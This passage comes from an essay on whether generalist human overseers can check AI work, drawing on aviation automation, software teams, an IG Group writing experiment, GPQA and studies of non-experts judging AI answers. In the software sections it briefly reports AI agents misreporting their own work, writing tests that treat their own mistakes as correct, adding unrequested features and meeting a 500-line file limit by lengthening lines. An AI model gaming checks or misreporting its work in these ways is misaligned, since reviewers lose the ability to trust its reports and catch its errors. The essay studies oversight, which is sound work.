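The pilots' thinking skills had held up much less well. When the researchers took away the navigation computer, nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

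Casner and colleagues also introduced faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed together, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times. The warning sounds when a plane is close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest.

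This fits Bainbridge's argument but doesn't prove that automation caused the errors. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which could mean that passive monitoring lets skills fade or that inattentive pilots are worse at both monitoring and navigating. The pilots also lacked one of the cockpit's main protections, a helpful copilot, so a normal crew would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

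### Air France 447

Unreliable airspeed readings had already led to the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which killed all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots took over. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The procedure for this was to keep the nose angle and engine thrust steady, but neither copilot called for it. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

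The aircraft left its safe flight range in less than a minute, then stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned to each pilot's display within about a minute of the original failure. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the problem began.

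The automation had handed control to people when flying became difficult, as Bainbridge described. But the copilots may never have had the skill they needed. The BEA found that neither had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their case is closer to Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators than to the loss of a skill they once had.

The equipment also misled them. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data used for the stall warning, so the warning stopped even though the plane was still stalled. It started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, and at least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

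The wider safety record is much more encouraging. McLucas and colleagues noted that US accident rates fell sharply in the 1970s as airlines added two-pilot jets, and that in 1980 US airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million scheduled passenger flights. Flying has become much safer since then, even as two-pilot crews became standard on the largest airliners. Better engines, collision warnings and training also contributed, so we can't tell from the trend how much removing the engineer affected safety. But the trend shows that an industry can take specialists out of the cockpit, and let the remaining crew get rusty at some tasks, without becoming more dangerous overall. Automation can save lives even when crews handle each emergency less well, if it makes emergencies rare enough.

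### What keeps pilots fit to take over

Aviation requires a pilot to have a licence and a type rating, a separate qualification for the kind of aircraft she flies, rather than relying on general good judgement. The Air France captain had commanded other airliners for years, but examiners judged him unfit after an A330 test flight in January 2007. He passed a month later, after more training. In the 15 months before the accident, he had eight training sessions or checks, some in simulators. One of the copilots had flown the outbound leg to Rio because he needed recent practice to keep his ratings valid.

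Still, all three men held the required licences and ratings. The BEA observed that crews know what inspectors expect and generally hide poor habits during a check flight. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures, which could explain why practice made no difference in their study. A pass therefore shows mainly that a pilot can handle the situations tested. After the accident, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular practice in recovering manually from stalls, including at high altitude.

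Pilots also check each other. One flies while the other monitors and points out mistakes. On flight 447 this partly worked, because the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but good enough for the first moments. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough. Later the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took over, but his colleague took control back almost immediately without saying so.

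The captain had not clearly said who was in charge while he rested. The less experienced copilot implicitly became his deputy, and neither copilot had been trained to fly with another copilot and no captain. A second person helps much less when it isn't clear who makes the final decision, so the BEA also asked for stricter criteria for relief captains.

### The argument over a single pilot

European rules require two pilots on every commercial passenger jet. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. Single-pilot flights from take-off to landing are a possible later step. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the cruise proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed rest periods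 would last two to two and a half hours.

In simulator tests, crews who had to end the rest period early found it hard to work as a team again. The resting pilot had only just woken up and didn't know what had been happening. This fits Bainbridge's point that people need time to get a feel for the process. The tests had few participants, who had no set procedure for briefing each other, so better procedures might help. Grogginess didn't measurably affect the crews' performance, but earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes.

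EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls would be as safe as having two. Its concerns include fatigue, a lone pilot becoming incapacitated, and the loss of cross-checks. It now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and to gather evidence while two pilots are still flying. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit.

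The FAA recently withdrew permission for single pilots to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). This is weak evidence of what a future airliner could do with better automation.

Unions oppose any reduction in cockpit crew. ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* argues that pilots can see, hear and smell trouble before sensors detect it. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*. ALPA made a similar case for the third crew member and lost, and its members' jobs are again at stake. But the second pilot is harder to replace than the engineer was. Removing the engineer still left two people who could catch each other's mistakes, while a lone pilot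 would have only the automation and perhaps someone on the ground.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The history of the cockpit gives the generalist forecast some support. Generalist overseers replaced specialists on board once designers had built much of the specialists' knowledge into reliable equipment. However, airlines and manufacturers still employ specialists on the ground to design, test and maintain that equipment, so the history fits the weak form of the forecast better than the strong one.

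Some of aviation's safeguards would also work elsewhere. The head of the advisory firm could regularly prepare a tax file without AI, or review files with planted errors. She could ask a second reviewer to form an opinion before seeing hers, and settle in advance who makes the final decision. Without such practice, her skills could fade as the pilots' did, and doctors and programmers may face the same problem.

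But a pilot's job is much narrower than the head of the firm's. Her type rating covers one aircraft or a few similar ones, whose behavior engineers understand well enough to simulate. The head of the firm oversees tax, law and finance, where rules change and clients bring new situations. There is no equivalent of the type rating for that combination, and a test that covered it would be hard to design.

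Failures in the air also show quickly. Crashes are hard to miss, so investigators can calculate accident rates and airlines can change their training in response. The deadline missing from the advice Anna received might cost her nothing until she sold the condo a year or more later, and she might never trace the loss back to the advice. Overseers who don't hear about their mistakes can't learn from them, and their employers can't easily tell whether they are any good.

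The slower pace is a big advantage because the head of the firm can usually call a tax specialist before she signs. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But the head of the firm can only use that time if she realises that something is wrong. The Air France crew at least heard the autopilot disconnect. Her position is closer to that of Casner's pilots with the lagging altimeter and the disabled warnings, except that they could compare it with other altimeters in the cockpit.

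## Software teams: the expert generalist as director and reviewer of AI code

Unlike the head of the advisory firm, a programmer who supervises AI can run the work and see what it does. Software is also the field where practitioners have described the expert generalist in most detail. In *Expert Generalists*, Joshi, Venkatraman and Fowler (2025) drew on their experience at the consultancy Thoughtworks to explain who these people are and how to hire and train them.

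### The Thoughtworks definition

Many software employers hire for experience with a specific tool. For example, they ask for at least three years of Java and turn away good Python programmers. Joshi and colleagues think this is a mistake, because someone who understands how programs work can learn another language quickly.

In their view, expertise has two sides. One is depth, a detailed command of how a single domain works. The other is the ability to learn fast, recognise the principles beneath changing tools, and apply them somewhere new. People get better at this by digging into one system after another until they see what the systems have in common. Joshi and colleagues list six traits of people who are good at it:

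- curiosity, which makes them want to know why an answer works before they use it
- collaborativeness, including a willingness to ask for help and be corrected
- customer focus, which stops them chasing every interesting new tool
- a preference for fundamental knowledge, which goes out of date slowly
- a blend of general skill and several deeper specialties
- sympathy for related domains, meaning a rough sense of how neighbouring fields work

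Joshi and colleagues are suspicious of anyone who claims to be a generalist but has no deep specialties. They want that depth to be in lasting subjects, such as keeping copies of data consistent across many machines, rather than in one company's product.

Some of these traits would help an overseer. A curious reviewer is less prone to automation bias because she wants to understand the code before she accepts it. Joshi and colleagues also value humility, which leads a newcomer to find out why an odd design exists before she changes it. That habit should make her less likely to override the AI when it is right.

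### Hiring and training

Instead of asking about particular products, Joshi and colleagues would ask job candidates how they handled a hard situation, when they entered an unfamiliar field and how they got up to speed, and how they work with people outside their discipline. Thoughtworks once hired an engineer who had worked only on industrial control systems and knew no general-purpose programming language. His questions in the interview impressed his interviewers, and he became a technical leader and later a product owner.

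That is one success, and we can't infer from it how often such hires fail. Joshi and colleagues admit that the skill is hard to assess, and that assessing it well often takes a lot of time from people who already have it. An employer without any expert generalists would therefore struggle to recognise one.

For training, Thoughtworks runs workshops in which developers build small versions of three well-known systems, each in a few hundred lines of code:

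- Kafka passes messages between programs. Developers store the messages in a log and must choose between saving each one immediately, which is safe, and saving them in batches, which is fast. When they add a second machine, they also have to decide which machine is in charge and when a message counts as safely copied.
- Kubernetes keeps programs running across many machines. Developers write a controller that keeps comparing what should be running with what is running, and corrects any difference.
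- Delta Lake stores large tables of data. Developers have to handle two people changing a table at once, so each writer checks whether the log has changed in the meantime and tries again if it has.

These systems belong to three specialties that companies usually keep apart: application development, infrastructure and data engineering. The workshops show developers that the same basic problems arise in all three. Joshi and colleagues say an engineer who understands Raft, a method for getting machines to agree on a shared record, can fix a stalled Kubernetes system that might baffle several people certified in Kubernetes.

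This is a good argument for generalists in software, because the knowledge distance between two specialties can be much smaller than their job titles suggest. The argument is weaker for the advisory firm because, although tax, contract law and finance overlap, no small set of principles would let someone who knows contract law work out the residence rule in Anna's case.

### Why these teams keep specialists

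Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of an expert generalist, who "doesn't know what they don't know" and can miss a vital technique that any specialist in the field would have used. They therefore want at least one deep specialist on the team for every core technology, though one or two are often enough. The specialist should work full-time with the team even if she isn't always busy, because waiting for answers hurts the team more than her idle hours do. She should also review her colleagues' work. Teams made up only of specialists, however, tend to miss whatever falls between their fields.

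So even the people who popularised the term in software don't support the strong form of the forecast. They expect AI to make expert generalists more valuable, because a language model can answer questions much as a specialist on the team would. But they also want the specialist to review colleagues' work, because she can raise problems that her colleagues never thought to ask about. A generalist can ask a model for a review too, but then she depends on it to identify what is missing, which the agent in Anna's case failed to do.

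All of this rests on what the three of them have seen at work. They didn't measure teams with and without expert generalists or count the errors each let through. Thoughtworks also has a commercial interest, because a consultancy can staff its projects more easily if clients accept generalists. In a Thoughtworks podcast, Fowler complained of clients who want three and a half years of experience with a product and object to a consultant with only three.

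### Do generalists gain, or does AI work around the silos?

After Thoughtworks brought senior engineers together in Utah in February 2026 to discuss AI, Fowler (2026) wrote in *Fragments* that language models were "eating specialty skills" and would reduce the need for specialists in particular layers of an application. He asked whether this would bring expert generalists more recognition, or whether AI would simply "code around the silos". For example, a marketing team that needs a customer database could learn to work with the data engineers, or it could have an agent build a separate database without ever speaking to them.

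*The future of software engineering* (2026), the report on the Utah meeting, gives some support to the first possibility. Participants described a new "middle loop" between writing code and releasing it, in which engineers direct AI agents and evaluate and fix their output. An engineer doing this has to divide a problem into pieces an agent can handle, judge how far to trust the results, and keep the overall design coherent while many agents work at once. The people who do it best sound a lot like Joshi and colleagues' expert generalists, because they have a strong grasp of how whole systems fit together.

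However, the attendees were senior engineers, who had reasons to think that senior engineers would remain important. Fowler joked about this himself, writing that it was fitting for such a group to feel they had a bright future.

A second retreat, in Switzerland at the end of June, produced more examples of people working around the silos. Thoughtworks' report on it, *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), describes a product manager and a designer who built features by themselves with agents while the team's engineer cleaned up after them. The team was very productive, but its leaders saw "a disaster in the making" because people had stopped working together. At another company, an accountant built an app with AI, connected it in a way the AI suggested, and accidentally exposed customer data to the internet.

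In his notes on the same retreat, Fowler describes a company that encouraged staff outside engineering to build their own software, then recoiled from the many unofficial systems that resulted. It is now building a platform to control them without losing the useful ones. The accountant had enough breadth to make an app but not enough depth to see that it was dangerous. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that AI lets people work across specialties without first becoming expert generalists.

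### How work changed at Anthropic

In August 2025, the AI developer Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents estimated that they used its model, Claude, in 59% of their work, and that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise.

Much of the new work was outside people's specialties. One back-end engineer built a complex interface with Claude, which surprised the designers. Yet more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check.

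Some engineers used Claude only in areas they knew well, so that they could verify the results, while others found it most useful where they knew least. One of Claude's proposals struck a security engineer as "really smart in the dangerous way". It resembled the work of a gifted beginner, and seeing the problem with it took experience.

The main worry was deskilling. Engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about losing the ability to supervise than about being unable to do the work alone. Some now occasionally solve problems by hand to maintain their skills, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. One engineer expected that reviewing AI's work properly would require more specialisation, contrary to the generalist forecast.

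The study records these worries but doesn't measure any loss of skill. The respondents weren't anonymous, they worked for the company that makes the product, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The models they used are well over a year old.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers a much larger group of users. A model read about 400,000 coding sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. It also judged whether the session succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

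| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up without any code, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. Formal background mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. These results are some of the best evidence for the weak form of the forecast, because a working knowledge of a field seems to be enough to direct an agent in it fairly well.

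Anthropic's study is much less informative about oversight. A session could count as a success even if the program contained an error that neither the user nor the tests noticed, and deep expertise should matter most for those errors. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have looked more expert when things went well. Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce. Her success would show the value of knowing accounting, not of judging work in an unfamiliar field.

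Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing the company's stock market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, the average amount of code added per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In the 2025 survey, some engineers already described themselves as managers of AI agents, and one estimated that at least 70% of his work had become reviewing and revising code. Claude's share of the wider work of developing new models is smaller. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) put it at 26%, up from almost none in February.

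More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, but someone is still responsible for it. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and now adds 4,500. At 300 lines an hour, a made-up but generous speed for careful reading, she would need 15 hours to read one day's code.

### Checking code without reading every line

Like Catalini and colleagues, participants at the Swiss retreat saw verification as the new bottleneck. They also questioned how much traditional code review, in which a colleague reads each change, had ever achieved. Thoughtworks reports that no participant could cite data on how many defects code review catches. Such data may exist elsewhere, but these companies were relying on human reviewers without knowing their detection rate.

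AI agents have sometimes misreported their own work, so a reviewer can't rely on their account of it and needs evidence she can check herself.

Tests are the most common way to check code. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the advisory firm asks an agent for a small program that tells clients whether a planned sale date meets the residence requirement in Anna's case. The program checks that the client has lived in the home for two years, but not that those years fall within the five before the sale. The reviewer tests it on the two sale dates Anna was considering, and it correctly approves both. It would also approve October 2027, which is too late, but the reviewer will test that date only if she suspects there is a deadline.

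It helps to write the tests before the code. Otherwise, as participants in Utah warned in *The future of software engineering*, an agent may make a mistake in a tax program and then write a test that treats the mistake as correct. Reviewers can also test the tests by checking coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, or by asking a second AI to break the program without making any test fail. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the code, such as turning "two years" into "three years", to see whether a test fails. But none of these checks reliably reveals the missing deadline. Testing Anna's two dates could run every line of the program, and mutation testing can't alter a condition that the agent never wrote.

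Another approach is to review the specification, the description of what the program should do, before the agent writes any code. The firm could ask for a table listing each combination of move-out date and sale date with the correct answer. A tax specialist who can't program could check that table and would probably notice the missing deadline. But the code may not follow even a good specification, and agents also add features nobody requested. Fowler tells of a team that spent three days working out who had asked for one such feature and whether anyone wanted it.

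The specification may also suit the wrong situation. Fowler repeats a story about a company that used machine learning to decide when to replace the air filters on its equipment. The models had been trained on data from equipment in the desert, where filters collect dust, but the company's equipment was in the Arctic, where they collect mosquitoes. Mosquitoes rot, and a thick enough layer can catch fire. The $100 billion cost given in the story seems exaggerated, but software like this could pass every test drawn from desert data, so somebody would have to ask where the data came from.

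Reviewing the architecture means looking at how the parts of a system connect and what each part is allowed to do. A reviewer who asked which parts of the accountant's app could be reached from the internet might have prevented the leak, even if every calculation was correct. The reviewer can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding an agent to touch client records. But the tax program could have a sound architecture and still be missing the deadline. Automatic rules can fail too. When a tool limited files to 500 lines, one agent complied by making the lines longer.

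The reviewer can also read a sample of the changes closely. Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious flaw, and she picks 50 at random. If she recognises every flaw she reads, the chance that she sees at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

If she recognises only half of these mistakes, her chance of finding one falls to about 22%. Even if she recognised every one, she would need to read about 300 changes to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn how often an agent makes common mistakes, but it is unlikely to find a rare one.

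She can improve her odds by reading more of the code that could do the most damage. Participants in Utah wanted companies to match the amount of checking to the harm an error could cause. Those at the Swiss retreat proposed three levels: people could build tools for themselves fairly freely, teams would need training, and anything for the whole company would need professional engineers. This only works if somebody can tell which code is dangerous, which the accountant apparently couldn't do.

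Companies also use AI for some of the checking. One team at the Swiss retreat combined automatic rules with three AI judges, and the share of changes accepted on the first attempt rose from about 60% to 80%. That saves time, but an accepted change can still be wrong, and Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots also applies here.

An expert generalist seems best suited to reviewing architecture, where knowledge of fundamentals helps most. Tests and specifications depend more on knowledge of the subject, but once a specialist has written a test for the five-year rule, it can run on every later version of the program.

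### Where the next reviewers learn

Engineers seem to learn to review code well largely by writing code and dealing with the consequences. In at least six sessions at the Swiss retreat, senior practitioners worried that junior engineers would no longer get this experience. Agents can take over junior engineers' tasks, and the senior engineers who might have taught them now spend the day working with agents.

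The Utah participants had been more optimistic about juniors. They thought AI made new engineers useful sooner, and worried more about mid-level engineers who joined during the industry's hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. Both groups could be right, since a junior can produce more in her first year and still understand less of what she produces. In Anthropic's survey, a senior engineer was sad that juniors asked him fewer questions, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster from Claude.

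Some companies are trying to protect this kind of learning. In one arrangement that Thoughtworks describes, a senior engineer leads a design discussion while juniors write the instructions for the AI, so they hear why she chooses one option over another. Thoughtworks also recommends exercises in which trainees work without AI and explain their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that the team behind Anthropic's coding tool began holding pair-programming lunches after people found it lonely to work mostly with agents. The team's engineering head said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work.

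## The IG experiment: can capable outsiders judge specialised AI output?

Software teams have many stories about people using AI to work outside their specialty, but few have measured the quality of the results. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) did so at IG Group, a British online trading company, in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. They asked people from three occupations to do the work of one of those occupations, gave some of them AI, and compared the quality of what they produced.

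### Planning an article and then writing it

The work was an article about investing for IG's website, which had to be clear, show up in search results and appeal to customers. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, breaks down the 78 participants, all IG employees:

- 12 web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job
- 26 marketing specialists, who do related work but don't usually write articles
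- 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work has nothing to do with articles

Researchers designed the experiment with IG's AI team in 2024 and randomly chose which participants could use the company's own generative AI tools, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026). Each participant planned an article by choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5.

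| Average grade | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts planned much better articles than the other two groups. With AI, all three groups did about equally well, and the outsiders beat the analysts who had no AI.

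In writing, AI brought the marketing specialists level with the web analysts, but the technology specialists stayed about half a point, or 13%, behind. AI hardly changed the quality of the technology specialists' articles. Harvard Business Review gives their average score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, so one of them has probably swapped the figures.

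Across all participants, AI cut planning time from about 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. A manager who looked only at output per hour might have thought the technology specialists had become capable writers.

The groups were small. If half of the 12 web analysts used AI, their average comes from six people, so the close match with the marketing specialists doesn't prove the two groups were equally good. The result for the technology specialists is somewhat more convincing, because they were the largest group and interviews helped explain why they did worse.

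### Good drafts that outsiders made worse

*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026; Bojinov also co-authored the experiment) reports from the interviews that the technology specialists approached the article as they would technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They took out what looked to them like marketing spin and cut articles below the best length for search engines. They also deleted calls to action, which are lines inviting readers to take a next step, such as opening an account. One data scientist did the opposite and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

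These edits were wrong overrides. The person in charge removed something useful from the AI's draft because she couldn't tell why it was there. A useful but unfamiliar feature can look just like a mistake to someone new to a field.

Harvard Business Review reports that many other technology specialists copied and pasted what the AI gave them. They didn't make the output worse, but they didn't catch any errors either. Bojinov told the workplace publication Charter that people in this position are "just performing at the baseline of the model". They might notice something blatantly wrong, but they generally can't improve the output.

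It is hard to tell how much of the half-point gap came from wrong overrides, because the web analysts and marketing specialists may have improved their drafts while the technology specialists left theirs as they were. Separating the two effects would require grading each draft before anyone edited it. Those grades would also show an employer whether the technology specialists should have left the drafts alone.

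Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by knowledge distance. Rand's analogy is a clarinettist, who could pick up another woodwind instrument fairly easily but would find a violin much harder. The marketing specialists didn't normally write articles, but they knew about customers and persuasion, so they could tell what a good article had to do and fix a draft that didn't do it. This suggests that people can judge and improve work they don't normally produce, which is encouraging for the generalist forecast.

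The "GenAI wall", as the researchers call it, appears when the person is far from the field and the task depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. Distance alone doesn't explain it, because the technology specialists were just as far from marketing when they planned their articles. One participant compared planning to imagining a marathon and writing to running it. A plan follows a template, and even a novice can see whether a list of headings is reasonable, but writing requires many small decisions about tone and emphasis that people learn to make mostly through experience.

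### What the result means for generalists

The technology specialists were working outside their own field and nobody had trained them to move between fields, so they were not expert generalists. Ideally, the engineers whom Joshi and colleagues want to hire would have asked why the draft ended with an invitation to open an account before deleting the invitation. We can't tell from the experiment whether such engineers would have done better.

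Expert generalists may be more like the marketing specialists, because someone with depth in several fields is more likely to know one that is close to a new task. But this advantage has limits. Candelon and Bojinov advise companies to work out the knowledge distances between their departments before moving people around. They think a marketing coordinator could move into writing content with AI's help, but a software developer probably couldn't without substantial retraining.

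Bojinov told Charter that he expects people to become broader within a domain, so that a company would employ marketing experts instead of people who do only search engine optimisation. Walmart's head of human resources has predicted that generalists will use AI to cover all the specialties within human resources. Both predictions are about generalists within one profession, whereas the head of the advisory firm works across tax, law and finance. It isn't clear whether her tax knowledge is as close to a contract as the marketing specialists' knowledge was to the articles, or as distant as the developers' knowledge was.

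Marketing copy is also unusual because judging it is partly a matter of taste. The grades measured how well an article met IG's standards, which included a preference for plain, direct prose. Tax rules, by contrast, are written down, which should help an outsider check a particular claim.

The experiment used AI from 2024, and a current system would presumably write better drafts. That would help the people who copied and pasted, but it would help less with those who cut whatever they didn't understand, because they would be cutting more good material. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move and recommend checking its position regularly.

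Finally, the participants had to produce their own articles rather than oversee a system, which may have encouraged them to rewrite. People who could only approve a draft or send it back might have done less damage. The doctors who edited an AI's plans in the g-AMIE trial came closer to oversight, but they were working in their own profession. A more direct test would give the same AI output, with known errors, to specialists, expert generalists and outsiders, and count the errors each group caught and the good work it spoiled.

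### Science questions that a web search doesn't settle

GPQA, a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives a second measure of knowledge distance. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts in those fields wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a person can't easily find the answers online.

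*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did. Experts with, or studying for, a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing would have given them 25%.

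AI systems have since overtaken the experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, whereas GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. By September 2026 another evaluator, Vals AI, had stopped running the test on new models because scores had levelled off near the top (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

The AI scores are for GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, but the human scores that Artificial Analysis prints beside them are for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so the human averages on it would be different. The AI's lead over a typical expert is therefore less certain than it looks, but its lead over outsiders is clear.

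GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, while an overseer has to check somebody else's answer. Overseers often treat the two as the same task. For example, most participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops began by grading the student tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's.

That method works badly once the AI is much better than the person. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 40 wrong. A non-expert who is right 34% of the time answers them all herself and flags every question where she and the AI disagree. If her mistakes are random, she flags 31 of the AI's 40 errors, but also 634 of its 960 correct answers. Fewer than 5% of her flags mark AI errors, hardly better than the 4% she would find by picking answers at random. An expert who is right 65% of the time would flag 35 errors and 336 correct answers, so only about 9% of her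 flags would mark AI errors.

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one if the checker has more than the answer to go on. An AI system can show its reasoning and link to its sources, and an outsider may spot a contradiction or a source that doesn't support the claim. GPQA's non-experts had no such help. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

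### Experiments in which people only check

At IG, data scientists edited marketing copy. Virk and Liu (2025) studied roughly the reverse in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, where marketing and sales professionals checked an AI system's data analyses. The ten participants in their first survey knew about marketing but had no professional experience of data science. They read plain-language explanations of eight analyses and listed every problem they noticed. Virk and Liu warned them before each task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

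The participants found some technical flaws, but not reliably. They missed several flaws that could have led to bad business decisions, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. One participant also objected to a correct choice because he wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which is usually a bad idea. If he had been in charge, he might have overridden a correct decision.

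They were especially poor at noticing what was missing. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most of them didn't object, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. They seem to have stopped using this knowledge when the topic was presented statistically. The head of the advisory firm might miss Anna's deadline in the same way, even if she had once known the rule.

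In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu divided each explanation into clear steps, and eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed the problem. When the explanation also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. Alternatives seemed to help in some other tasks, but the survey was too small to show why.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot and could change their answers. They knew that the chatbot was usually right but sometimes wrong. Its initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

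People got 55% right alone. After talking to the chatbot they got 69%, which was worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answers. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They were better at catching the AI's errors and got 73%, still no better than the AI alone.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong, which gives a rough detection rate of 38%. They ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 18% of the cases where the AI was right, which gives a rough estimate of wrong overrides. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants lost more right answers than they gained. The 38% also overstates how often they detected errors, because in 20 of those 72 cases the chatbot itself changed to the right answer during the conversation.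 In 40 of the 72, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what the chatbot told them.

In a second study, participants could research the AI's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. This suggests that looking things up may not make up for a generalist's missing knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had done better than either people or the AI alone. Part of the explanation seems to be that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. A broad education would help with that, because a generalist knows something about more subjects. But the advantage shrinks as AI systems come to know everything a generalist knows.

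The chatbot and the AI in Virk and Liu's study are old by current standards. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a different kind of help. They recruited 507 people and asked them which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject was true. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude, each defending a different statement, while others read an exchange with a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

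Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, but didn't improve with the single adviser (51% before and 49% after). When groups voted after reading the debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy reached 65%. Discussion within the groups didn't improve it further.

The single adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the false statement, so it was much less reliable than an ordinary AI system. 58% is also only slightly better than chance. Debate might still help catch omissions. If the head of the firm had a second AI system argue against the advice to Anna, that system might point out that she would lose the tax break if she waited too long, unless it missed this too.

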